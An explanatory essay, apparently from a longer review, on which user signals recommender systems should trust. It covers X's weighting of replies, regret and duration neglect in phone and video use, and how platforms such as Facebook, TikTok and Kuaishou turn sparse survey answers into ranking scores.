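Epstein and colleagues' study of X compares several actions by the same users. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed, such as caring, tradition or security. The researchers then scored how closely each person's ranking of their own values matched the values in the posts they followed, saw and acted on. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

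Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30 on average. Since following is a deliberate choice, this supports the hypothesis that deliberate actions are better evidence than passive viewing. Among posts from those same accounts, the ones X's algorithm was more likely to promote scored −0.15 (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a second sample, the score was again clearly negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04.

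To find out why, the researchers recorded what people liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours.

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Writing a reply usually takes the most effort of the three but had the weakest match with people's values, while reposting, which can take two taps, had the strongest. Epstein and colleagues propose that people, and Democrats in particular, reply to posts to confront them. The algorithm then shows more of these posts because they attract replies, which leads to more confrontation.

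Replies are rare, but X weights them heavily. The researchers cite the company's 2023 documentation, which gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies made up 6.8 per cent of predicted actions, the same share as in the recorded data, and every other action counted as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score. X's August 2026 code uses a ratio of ten to one, before any bonus for friends, which would reduce that share to about two-fifths, still enough to affect the order of a feed.

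The evidence on individual behaviour is thin, though. The browser extension recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only about 65 of these can have been replies, split between supporters of two parties. The researchers didn't test whether changing the weight on replies would change the feed. They describe their findings as consistent with the confrontation account and write that future work must test it causally and with more statistical power.

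Still, the pattern makes sense because an action can take effort without being an endorsement. Reporting a post takes thought and several taps, but no platform treats it as a request for similar posts. A repost puts someone else's words in front of the user's own followers, so people mostly repost what they are happy to be associated with. A reply can express anything from gratitude to contempt. Someone might spend twenty minutes correcting a stranger's claim about vaccines and be proud of the reply, but still not want more such claims in their feed.

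Hostile replies would also distort the correction that Agan and colleagues suggest. A provocative post attracts many replies and few likes. If the platform classed replying as the slow, trustworthy action, it would treat the high reply rate as the more accurate signal and raise the post's score further. A platform would have to know what an action means before deciding how much its effort should count. X's extra weight for replies between people who follow each other is a rough attempt at this, since they probably argue less than strangers.

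### Watching without wanting to

Passive viewing still isn't a good signal, because people also keep watching things they don't want. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two states that a click log records as interest. Hesitation is uncertainty about whether an item is worth having, which takes extra time and thought to resolve. Tolerance follows when the person keeps going, finds that they are not interested, and has wasted their time.

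The researchers ran two surveys through CSDN, a large Chinese community for software developers, and got 5,556 and 2,879 usable responses. In the first, 94 per cent said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59 per cent said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time after looking at something for a long time and losing interest. About 70 per cent said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. That last figure is probably too high, because people often threaten to leave services they keep using. Software developers may also be less patient with recommendation systems than other people.

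Hesitation is hard to detect in a log because much of it happens before the person does anything. Zou and colleagues suggest recording signs of it, such as lingering on a product page without acting, skipping ahead in a video or speeding it up. In practice, they detect tolerance, using a different rule for each platform. On the shopping site Taobao, they count a click as tolerance if the user doesn't then save the product, add it to the cart or buy it. On the video app Kuaishou, they count a view as tolerance if the user watches a smaller proportion of the video than their own average. Comparing users with their own average is sensible, because a habitual skipper who watches half of a video may be more interested than a patient viewer who watches two-thirds.

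Both rules flag a lot of innocent behaviour. A shopper may enjoy looking at expensive watches without intending to buy one. Everyone watches some videos for less time than their own average, so the Kuaishou rule would label some views as tolerance even in a week when the viewer enjoyed everything.

In the Taobao records, people with more tolerated clicks in one week were more likely to click less in the next. The researchers take this as a sign that tolerance drives people away. But anyone who is unusually active on Taobao one week will have more clicks of every kind, including tolerated ones, and will probably be less active the next week, whether or not they wasted any time.

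Their experiment on a Chinese video platform is better evidence. The platform's model had counted every click as a success. In two test groups of 80,000 users each, the researchers counted a click as a failure if the person then watched less than their usual proportion of a video. In two more groups, they counted such a click as a partial success, with less weight the further the viewing fell short. The share of users who came back the next day rose in all four groups, with average increases over a week ranging from 0.15 to 0.67 per cent.

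The daily results range from a fall of 1.82 per cent to a rise of 2.70 per cent. With that much variation, none of the four weeks alone would rule out zero effect. Together they look more convincing, because the change was positive on 21 of the 28 days. Total time on the platform fell by more than 1 per cent in three of the groups and barely moved in the fourth. A system that ranked by viewing time would have counted this as a loss, although more people came back. The researchers didn't ask users whether they were more satisfied, so the experiment can't show that the lost minutes were ones people regretted.

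### Searching by habit and following out of inertia

Searching and following avoid the main problem with replies, because people rarely search for a topic or follow an account unless they want to see it. But these signals have other problems.

Zou and colleagues list switching to the search box among the ways people show that they don't want what the system has offered. When people search for that reason, their search terms are valuable because they show what the person wanted instead. However, people also search out of habit or worry, so a search may be no more reflective than scrolling, even though it is an explicit request. Someone may look up the same share price ten times a day, or type in an ex-partner's name every night and wish they hadn't.

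Counting searches gives compulsive ones too much weight, because those are the ones people repeat. One search for evening classes could be better evidence of a person's plans than fifty searches for a share price. Counting each topic only once a week would reduce this bias, but it would also undervalue a serious interest that someone pursues every day. None of these studies measured how much searching people do by habit, so it is hard to tell how large the correction should be.

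A follow has the opposite problem, because the person chooses once and the platform keeps acting on that choice for years. Someone who followed thirty wedding planners before getting married may still see table decorations long afterwards. The score of 0.30 on X suggests that the accounts people follow still broadly fit their values, but it doesn't measure this kind of staleness, because a person's values probably stay the same after the wedding even though they no longer need table decorations.

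The platform could drop accounts whose posts the user keeps scrolling past. That would remove wedding planners who are no longer needed, but also a lecture series the user still means to watch, which would put impulsive behaviour ahead of a deliberate choice. It would be safer to ask users occasionally whether they still want to see an account. One answer covers all of the account's future posts, so this takes far fewer questions than asking about individual posts. The answers may not always reflect what users want to see, since some may keep following a cousin only because the cousin would notice if they stopped.

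## Do people judge what they watched differently afterwards?

The most direct way to learn whether people endorse what they watched is to ask them afterwards, but their answer will depend on when they give it. Someone who watches short videos in bed for forty minutes feels amused or bored from moment to moment. They could rate the whole session when they close the app, or evaluate it the next morning, based on what they still remember and how tired they are.

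### What people leave out when they sum up

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, compared the first two of these. They had 32 students in Berkeley watch short, plotless films while moving a slider to show, second by second, how good or bad they felt. Six films were pleasant, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as one of an amputation. Each student saw some films in a short version and others in a version about three times as long. After each film, they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

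Tripling the length of the pleasant films barely changed their average overall rating, which was 49.7 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones. Discomfort at the unpleasant films rose from 55.2 to 65.3, but the slider readings also got worse as those films went on. Once the researchers controlled for the most intense moment and the last ten seconds, length was almost uncorrelated with the rating (average correlations of 0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for unpleasant ones). Psychologists call this pattern duration neglect. The students had noticed the difference in length, since they guessed that the long versions lasted twice as long.

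The peak-end rule is the proposal that people rate an experience by its most intense moment and its final one. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which people judged a stranger's discomfort from scores given every five minutes. People thought the series 2, 5, 8 was worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second adds five more minutes of discomfort. The second series has the higher total, 19 against 15, but the average of its peak and final scores is lower, 6 against 8, which matches people's judgments.

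The film experiment is better evidence for duration neglect than for the exact peak-end rule. The peak and end together correlated at 0.78 with the ratings of pleasant films, but the average feeling across the whole film added no new information, so people may have been reporting a rough average. For unpleasant films, the ending added almost no information beyond the peak. Fredrickson (2002) later described the evidence for the rule as "robust, but qualified".

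If the rule holds for a viewing session, a longer session can contain more pleasure and still get a worse rating. The numbers here are invented:

| Session | Enjoyment in each minute | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 3, 3, 6, 3, 3, 5 | 23 | 5.5 |
| Twelve minutes | The same, then 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 29 | 3.5 |

A service that aimed for high session ratings would stop after six minutes or save its best clip for last, while one that aimed for total enjoyment would keep going. An enjoyment rating wouldn't show either service whether the session had been too long, because people may rate forty pleasant minutes about as highly as ten. This extrapolates from an experiment whose longest film lasted about two minutes, but it is a reason to ask about something other than enjoyment.

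### Meaning and regret in daily phone use

In *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018) point out that pictures of kittens can cheer a person up and still feel meaningless, while a sad apology to a former girlfriend can feel meaningful. They asked people about meaning through experience sampling, which interrupts daily life with short questions. For two weeks, 45 American adults answered prompts on their phones at the start, middle or end of using an app. The prompts covered 9,318 of 86,402 sessions.

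At the end of a session, people rated how far they felt they had spent their time on something meaningful, on a scale from 1 to 7. Browsing social media without interacting with anyone scored 0.67 points lower than productive use, and entertainment scored 0.56 lower. Scores were a further 0.68 points lower when people used the phone out of habit rather than for a specific purpose.

People also seemed to lose sight of their purpose during sessions. At the start, 65.6 per cent said they had a specific goal, compared with 51.4 per cent in the middle and 55.7 per cent at the end. However, these answers come from different sessions, because people were asked only once per session. Part of the drop may be due to sessions shorter than 15 seconds, which could appear only in the first group and many of which were probably quick, purposeful checks of the weather or a bank balance. Between start and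 end, the share fell by 9.8 percentage points for social media and not at all for productive use, which fits the idea that feeds distract people from what they came for.

*Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) examined which app features people regretted using. Its 29 participants in South Korea, nearly all students, used Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk as usual for a week. After some sessions, a timeline showed them which features they had just used, and they tapped any they regretted. The prompt disappeared after five minutes, so all answers came soon after the session. Participants answered 4,069 prompts and reported regretting at least part of the session in 26.5 per cent of cases. The share was 41.9 per cent for Instagram, 33.2 for Facebook, 22.0 for YouTube and 18.1 for KakaoTalk.

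In 60 per cent of the sessions with any regret, people regretted only part of what they had done. They were less likely to regret chatting, searching and uploading than browsing feeds, stories and recommended videos. This supports giving deliberate actions more weight, although the finding doesn't cover angry replies to strangers. Early in a session, people tended to regret browsing feeds of accounts they followed when they found nothing new there. After ten minutes or more, they mostly regretted recommended posts and videos. Several had opened an app to send a message and drifted into something else, or had promised themselves one short video before bed.

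Even this level of detail is too coarse for ranking, which requires data on which videos each person regrets. One participant who liked dancing did not regret the dance videos among Instagram's suggested posts, a feature that others called useless. Some participants wanted to pick out particular YouTube videos they regretted, but could not do so on the timeline.

### Longer than intended

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, covers short video along with other social media. Over a week, 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, reported on 1,445 sessions. After closing an app, they rated their regret from 1 to 7 and said whether they had spent less or more time than intended. Average regret was 3.46. It was highest for YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61), and lowest for LinkedIn (1.70).

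YouTube therefore comes out worst here, but it did much better than Instagram in Cho and colleagues' study. The results aren't directly comparable, because they counted a session as regretted if the person regretted any part of it, whereas Ahmed and colleagues asked for one rating of the whole session. The participants were also in different countries, several years apart. A platform shouldn't treat either order as a fixed ranking of apps by regret.

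Regret correlated more strongly with how far a session exceeded the length the person intended (0.48) than with how long it lasted (0.20). When the researchers included both in one statistical model, the estimated effect of length halved, while the effect of exceeding the intended length hardly changed. This suggests that a long session is mostly a problem when the person meant it to be shorter.

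However, participants reported their intentions from memory only after the session, on the same screen where they rated their regret. Someone who felt bad about watching TikTok could easily decide that they had only meant to look for a minute. A better test would ask people when they open the app how long they plan to stay, then compare that with how long they stayed, although asking might make them stop sooner.

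The correlation between regret and meaningfulness was only −0.18, so many sessions must have been both meaningful and regretted, or neither. A service that promoted meaningful videos would choose differently from one that avoided regrettable videos, even if both surveyed users at the same moment.

The researchers also tried to predict, before a session began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. Predictions from phone data, such as the hour and the previous day's screen time, were modestly accurate on average, but they met the researchers' threshold for individual use for only five of 19 participants. None of the data concerned the videos, so an app might use such a model to decide when to suggest a break, but not which video to show next.

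### Hours and days later

The ideal way to find out whether judgements change with time is to ask the same people about the same items more than once. Fredrickson and Kahneman did this on a small scale, having students rate all the films again at the end of the 90-minute session. The second ratings closely matched the first, which isn't surprising for 16 distinctive films, especially as people could remember their earlier answers.

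The two researchers ran a second experiment with 96 students, who ranked the films at the end of the session by how pleasant or unpleasant most people would find them. Half knew about this task beforehand and could judge the films as they watched, while the other half had to rank them from memory. The average rankings of the unpleasant films were similar in both groups, but those of some pleasant films differed considerably. On a scale from 1 to 8, the short film of a puppy averaged 3.7 with advance warning and 5.0 from memory, while the short film of waves on a beach averaged 4.6 with warning and 3.4 from memory. Judging from memory can therefore change which of two pleasant films seems better, even within an hour or so.

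The evidence on timing is indirect for phones. Ahmed and colleagues found no relationship between regret and how long people took to answer, but they discarded answers that came more than an hour after the session. In *Using Screenshot Data to Examine the Phone Use People Regret*, Guo, Fu and colleagues had 17 Android users review screenshots of their own phone use at the end of each day and mark the sessions they regretted. The users regretted unintended use the most, which resembles what people say straight after a session. But the screenshots reminded them of things they would probably have forgotten, and they were different people from those asked straight after a session.

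Cho and colleagues suspect that regret sometimes grows over time. For example, someone may enjoy a very interesting video and regret it only hours later, when they haven't finished an assignment. None of these studies tracked people's opinions of a single video from when they watched it to the next day or week, so we don't know how often people change their minds.

### Is hindsight the better judge?

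Judging a show in hindsight has a clear advantage because the temptation to watch has passed. By breakfast, a viewer no longer wants the extra episode they wanted at midnight, so present bias can't inflate how much they value it.

But people's judgments the next morning aren't neutral either. Suppose an episode gives 5 units of pleasure at midnight and causes 3 units of tiredness the next day. Counting both in full, the net benefit is 2, so the episode is worth watching. At midnight, a viewer who multiplies later effects by 0.4 sees a net benefit of 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.8. At breakfast, the viewer is tired and the pleasure is in the past. If they now multiply that pleasure by 0.4, the result is 0.4 × 5 − 3 = −1, and they regret an episode that was worth watching. The standard model of present bias doesn't cover past rewards, so discounting them this way is an assumption. If it is roughly right,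 people looking back will recognize real mistakes but also regret some viewing that was worthwhile.

Regret also depends on what else the person could have been doing. Cho and colleagues use a theory in which people regret an action when they think the best alternative would have given them more. Their participants regretted using their phones during lectures, at meals with friends and before going to sleep. Someone might regret watching a video in a lecture but be glad to watch the same video on a train. A system trained on that regret without data on the circumstances would treat the video itself as bad.

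Guilt may make people judge their leisure too harshly. Cho and colleagues warn that their participants, students at a top university in the middle of a semester, may have been especially sensitive about wasted time. Some of Lukoff and colleagues' participants called entertainment meaningless because it produced nothing. But when Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) asked people what they would rather have done than the phone use they regretted, the answers leaned towards relaxation, friends and the outdoors rather than work. So regret isn't only about productivity, although people may find a walk more appealing when they answer a questionnaire than when they could take one.

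Asking people whether an activity was meaningful is particularly likely to undervalue rest. Lukoff and colleagues interviewed a customer service worker who turned to his phone to stay calm after callers swore at him, and a father who played games in the kitchen because he couldn't step outside every time his three children got hectic. Both found this helpful but might not call it meaningful. Participants disagreed about how well such escapes worked. Most of the praise was for relief from stress or anger, and participants were less convinced when they had been bored or tired. One said browsing Facebook never made her feel better but she did it anyway.

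People's mood when they answer could also affect how much regret they report. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was 0.30 points higher for sessions between midnight and ten in the morning, after adjusting for session length, and suggest that those sessions competed with sleep. But tired people may also give more negative answers, and a session at nine in the morning may not have replaced any sleep. The researchers also report more regret after people had been using work apps, but the estimate was so uncertain that there may be no effect.

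People may also give the answer they think they should. Everyone in these studies knew that researchers would read their answers, and none of the studies compared this with a more private way of asking. A platform could partly correct for this by comparing each answer with that person's usual answers, since stable differences between people accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in regret in Ahmed and colleagues' data. This would help with someone who regrets everything, but not with someone who always feels guilty about reality television even when it does them good.

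### Should memory or experience count?

Even an honest, well-rested viewer may later judge an evening differently from how it felt. Suppose someone laughs at thirty clips and can't recall any of them the next day. If experience is what counts, the laughter was still good for them. Fredrickson and Kahneman's principle that extra pleasant moments should improve an episode supports this view. But students in their study violated this principle by rating a longer film of waves lower than a shorter one, even though on average they had enjoyed the longer film throughout.

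The opposing view is that more matters in people's lives than the sum of their pleasant moments. Fredrickson suggests that moments with personal meaning may dominate what people remember of an experience. If so, people who forget the thirty clips and remember one conversation may be identifying what mattered to them. The students' lower rating for the waves is also useful, because a service can learn from it that they had seen enough waves.

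The dispute matters less for choosing between two clips of similar length. People's overall ratings followed how they had felt while watching fairly closely, so both views would usually favour the same clip. The views differ on whether to show another clip at all, and that decision depends at least as much on what else the viewer could be doing as on how much they would enjoy the clip.

### What would validate regret

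Regret does not reliably predict what people do next, though it should predict what they choose when they aren't tempted if it reveals what they would endorse. Cho and colleagues' participants kept returning to features they regretted using, which the researchers explain as impulsive choice. That is plausible, but the idea that regret reveals what people would endorse can't be refuted if every repeat is explained as temptation and every change of habit is treated as proof of regret.

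Choices made in advance would be a better test. A service could ask people on Sunday whether to hide suggested posts for the coming week, then check whether those who had regretted the posts most often were more likely to accept. One participant in Cho and colleagues' study wished KakaoTalk had no news tab because he kept ending up there after chatting. In Lukoff and colleagues' closing survey, people wanted to spend less time on social media, the type of use they had found least meaningful. But both answers are stated preferences, and the same guilt could have produced them.

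Some evidence comes from behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues cite a six-week field experiment in which 280 people used One Sec, an app that adds a short wait and a chance to turn back before another app opens. Participants opened the delayed apps 57 per cent less often. Many of the openings they skipped can't have mattered much to them, but even a short wait puts people off some things they would have enjoyed.

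A stronger experiment would randomly give some users fewer of the items that a model predicts they will regret. It would record how they felt while watching, ask them about specific items the next day and again a week later, and then let them choose whether to keep the new feed for another month. If they enjoyed their sessions less at the time but still chose to keep the feed, that would be good evidence for trusting hindsight. If most of them asked for the old feed back and were still glad a month later, their regret was probably a poor guide.

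## How do platforms turn survey answers into a ranking signal?

In the studies of regret, a few dozen people answered questions about their own phone use. A platform that wants to rank by such judgements needs one for every pairing of user and candidate video. It usually starts with an item-level survey, which asks a sample of users about one specific item, such as whether it was worth their time. It then trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have answered, adds the prediction to the ranking score, and runs an experiment to see what changes.

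Much of what outsiders know about this practice comes from the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Eighteen people from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute spent eight hours discussing 20 propositions about ranking. Five of the seven platforms were already using item-level surveys. Most of the platforms' data stayed private, so the paper cites public evidence alongside each claim, some of it from leaked Facebook documents.

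YouTube was among the first to describe a ranking system that predicts survey answers. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) presents a system with several competing objectives. Some are satisfaction objectives, for which a neural network predicts survey answers, and others are engagement objectives, such as time spent watching (KDnuggets, *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, 2019). YouTube's Cristos Goodrow confirmed in 2021 that the company used the responses it received to predict answers for everyone. Facebook said the same year that it predicted whether people would find a post worth their time. Pinterest lists in-app surveys as one of two main sources of its non-engagement signals, alongside independent assessments of quality, usually by people who label content by hand (Search Engine Land, *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it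 shifts focus to non-engagement signals*).

### One answer in ten thousand views

Surveys interrupt people, so platforms show few of them, and most people ignore the ones they see. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou attaches a survey to about 0.5 per cent of video views and that users respond to fewer than 2 per cent of those surveys. At those rates, a billion views produce about five million surveys and fewer than 100,000 answers. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that TikTok also has answers for less than one view in 10,000.

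Those few answers contain information that engagement data lacks. In the workshop paper's example, someone likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, and the platform can't tell whether they like the Grammys, the celebrity or her dress. TikTok asks people in one survey whether they liked a video they had just watched, and in another whether the video is suitable for the platform. People who answer no to the second question get a list of reasons to choose from, including "hateful", "spammy" and "uninteresting".

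A platform also chooses who gets a survey, whereas most likes and comments usually come from a small, keen minority. Random selection gives people who rarely like or comment a chance to give their opinion. It also makes the answers harder for creators to solicit, because a creator can ask all their followers to save a post but can't know which of them will get a survey about it.

Which viewings get rated depends on when the survey appears. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that they have seen enough to judge. People who give up on a misleading video after three seconds are therefore rarely asked about it. Meta's researchers have also put surveys on videos that people skipped, which covers more disappointments but includes people who barely know what they are rating.

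In both cases, people answer while they are still in the feed. Kuaishou wants this, and Li and colleagues describe their survey as a measure of the immediate experience. These answers are better evidence of enjoyment than clicks, but they don't show how people judge the experience in hindsight.

### Predicting the missing answers

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the system now in use for short videos on Facebook. Each day, Meta asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. This model mainly uses predictions that the large ranking model already makes, such as how likely the user is to like or share the video, along with some other information about the user and the video.

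Because the model is small, it needs far fewer survey answers than a large one would. The platform mostly uses the answers to learn how to weigh the engagement predictions it already had. Suppose people watch both pranks and cookery videos to the end, but report more of the pranks and give them lower ratings. The model can learn to give less weight to a high predicted watch time when the predicted chance of a report is also high. But if two videos have the same inputs, the model has to give them the same score, even if people would be glad to have seen only one of them.

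TikTok uses two models to get more training examples from its survey answers. The first, called the teacher, learns from surveyed views and can use what the person did after the video started, such as liking or reporting it. It then predicts the answers for views without a survey. TikTok discards the low-confidence predictions and trains a second model, the student, on the rest together with the real answers. The student doesn't get the likes and reports because it has to score a video before the person sees it. The teacher's predictions give the student far more examples to learn from, but they make up nearly all of those examples and are based partly on engagement.

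At Kuaishou, clicks so outnumbered survey answers that the answers had little effect on a model trained on all the data together. Li and colleagues added a separate set of parameters that only survey answers can change, and the main model uses what those parameters have learned. They also train the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying, using a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method used to train language models.

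Even with these techniques, the predictions are often wrong. When Facebook's model predicts that a video matches someone's interests, it is right 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 per cent for the rule of thumb Meta used before. The model also finds 66.1 per cent of the matching videos, up from 45.4 per cent.

### What a correlation of 0.2 buys

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers are both normally distributed, the video with the higher prediction would also get the better answer in about 56 per cent of randomly chosen pairs.

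But a feed shows only the top of a long list. If scores are normal, the top 10 per cent of videos by prediction have predictions that average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their actual satisfaction is higher by the correlation times that amount:

0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations

If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, selecting items by their predicted answers raises the average answer by about a third of a point. Perfect predictions would raise it by 1.75 points. With the actual, imperfect predictions, keeping only the top 1 per cent of items would raise it by about 0.53 points.

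Real gains could be larger, because a single tap on a survey is a noisy measure of what someone thinks, and the prediction may track their opinion better than it tracks their answer. Gains could also be smaller. Some people rate everything highly, and a model can reach 0.2 partly by learning who they are, which doesn't help order the videos in any one person's feed. Earlier stages that favour engagement have also already filtered the candidates, which may leave less variation in satisfaction to exploit, and no platform ranks by survey predictions alone.

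The average also hides differences between topics and users. Several platforms at the workshop said that the same model could perform differently on cats and on politics, or for different users, and that they might need to collect extra survey answers where it performed badly.

### Adding the prediction to the score

TikTok gives each survey prediction its own weight in the ranking score. Facebook also uses its prediction in the final score, modestly raising videos with high predicted interest and lowering those with low predicted interest. Meta uses the predictions earlier as well, when the system gathers candidates, so they can help a video reach the final list, which reordering that list can't do.

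Another Meta team changes the score only when the prediction is fairly confident. In Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues' *Retentive Relevance* (2026), p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, and the rule is:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

In the invented example from X, the calm essay scored 0.10 and the provocative post about 0.147. Suppose α is 0.03, β is 0.2, and p is 0.80 for the essay and 0.20 for the post. The essay's score rises to 0.13, the post's falls to 0.147 − 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.111, and the essay ranks first. If the post's p is 0.40 instead, its score stays at 0.147 and it still ranks first. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 80 per cent of the predictions that earn a bonus are right, but only about 60 per cent of those that trigger a penalty, so many of the videos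 that lose rank would have received a good answer from that user.

### What the live tests found

| Test | Survey answers | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (Yu and colleagues) | "Inappropriate" down 1.62% | Dislikes down 2.27%, reports down 1.47% | Up 0.01% |
| Kuaishou, two parts of the service (Li and colleagues) | "Satisfied" up 0.93% and 0.53% | Watch time up 0.56% and 0.46% | Up 0.042% and 0.043% |
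| Facebook Reels (Meta) | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84% | Total engagement up 5.2% | Up, no figure given |

Survey answers improved in every test, which shows that the predictions are good enough to improve what people see, by the measure each platform chose. However, each company judged its model by the same kind of question it had used for training. A model that learned to please people when they were surveyed, but left them feeling worse later, would also pass these tests.

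Engagement rose along with satisfaction on Kuaishou and Facebook. Li and colleagues take the extra viewing as a sign of sustained value, although their test lasted only seven days. The increase suggests that these systems mainly found videos that people both wanted to watch and rated well. If the surveys had often identified videos that people watch but don't endorse, we might expect viewing to fall, at least at first, as it did in three of the four groups when Zou and colleagues stopped counting every click as a success. Companies are also more likely to launch and publicise a survey model that raises engagement than one that lowers it, so the published results may not be typical.

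A 15-day Facebook test in 2020 gives more direct evidence of a conflict. Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely people were to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The figure comes from internal documents that the workshop paper cites. The documents suggest that people engage with some political falsehoods that they don't rate highly when asked, though a fall in misinformation views is not the same as a rise in reflective interest.

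Platforms can also use surveys to judge a change that relies on some other signal. In 2022, Facebook tested a model that used lightweight negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, to predict whether a user would dislike a post. People use negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones, yet adding this feedback raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3 per cent. Answers about whether posts helped people to understand political issues improved by 3.9 per cent, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent. This is a fairer test than the ones in the table, because the model predicted dislikes rather than the survey answers that Facebook used to judge it.

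### Asking people whether they will come back

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others didn't. The workshop paper identified no clear public evidence of this. Bakhshi and colleagues have since provided some, in work that Meta staff first circulated in October 2025 and published in May 2026. Their survey asks how likely the person is to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", rather than asking about the video they have just seen.

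They compared this question with two others, one asking whether a video was worth the user's time and the other asking how closely it matched their interests. From December 2024 to January 2025, they collected between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each question in 18 countries. They tried to predict whether each person would return to watch videos the next day. Their basic model used 28 days of past engagement, the same day's activity, and details of the user and the video.

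| Information used | Correct predictions, everyone | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that stated intentions contain information missing from engagement data and the other surveys. But that information may be about the person rather than the video. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after a dull clip. The answer would then be especially informative for new users, because the platform has little other evidence of their habits. A second measure of accuracy, how well the model separates people who return from people who don't, did improve most for users with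 little history, from 0.63 to 0.70.

The comparison is also a poor guide to which question to rank by, because it shows whether an answer predicts who will return, not whether showing people better-rated videos gives them a reason to. Answers about whether videos matched people's interests hardly helped to predict who would return, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels by predicted interest increased retention.

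For the live test, the researchers trained a model to predict answers about returning and used it with the bonus-and-penalty rule for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026, or roughly one extra session for every 3,300. (The paper labels its results as both per cent and percentage points, but only per cent makes sense for a count of sessions.) Reported content fell by 1.36 per cent and taps on "not interested" by 2.6 per cent. The model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so some of these declines may have come simply from avoiding videos that people tend to report.

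This question asks what people expect to do rather than what they want to do, so even a very accurate answer might not reveal reflective interest. Smokers can confidently predict that they will smoke tomorrow even if they want to quit. Similarly, a participant in Cho and colleagues' study who kept returning to features they regretted could answer "very likely" every time. The paper's subtitle refers to long-term user value, but the paper states that next-day returns and a 14-day experiment don't establish it.

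### People who don't answer

When fewer than 2 per cent of people respond to a survey, those who do may not be representative. Google researchers Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that people were more likely to answer when they were satisfied. A model trained on the raw answers will therefore overestimate satisfaction with videos whose disappointed viewers don't respond.

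The standard correction for uneven response rates is inverse propensity weighting. The platform predicts how likely each person was to answer the survey and gives more weight to answers from people who were less likely to respond.

| | Habitual | Reluctant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly satisfied | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of answering | 4% | 1% | |
| Answers | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 16 | 2 | 18 |

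The raw figure is 18 out of 25, or 72 per cent. Each habitual respondent should stand for 25 people and each reluctant one for 100, so the weighted figure is (16 × 25 + 2 × 100) out of 1,000, which gives the true 60 per cent. The drawback is that the five reluctant respondents account for half of the result, and if one of them taps the wrong button, the estimate moves by ten points.

Traverse and colleagues found that weighting survey answers made predictions more accurate for groups that seldom respond, without making them less accurate for other groups. Ranking by the corrected predictions also raised satisfaction in a live test. In a TikTok experiment, complaints about sexual content fell by 1.44 per cent in the raw answers and by 3.9 per cent in the weighted ones.

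Weighting works only if the platform has data on what makes people answer. If the model has the same data on all 500 reluctant people, but the annoyed ones never respond, the group's few answers will still be too favourable, and multiplying them by 100 won't correct that. Weighting also doesn't correct for people who tap at random to dismiss the survey, a problem that Yu and colleagues leave for future work.

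### Choosing the question

Small changes in wording can change the answers considerably. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry, or between asking whether you like a post and whether it is good for the world. The questions in each pair measure different things. For example, a user may love a cruel joke and still think it is bad for the world.

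Several participants also said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Even a passable video can be "worth your time", so the question barely distinguishes it from an excellent one. In 2018, YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Meta converts answers to yes or no, which loses any remaining distinction between a 4 and a 5 if both count as yes.

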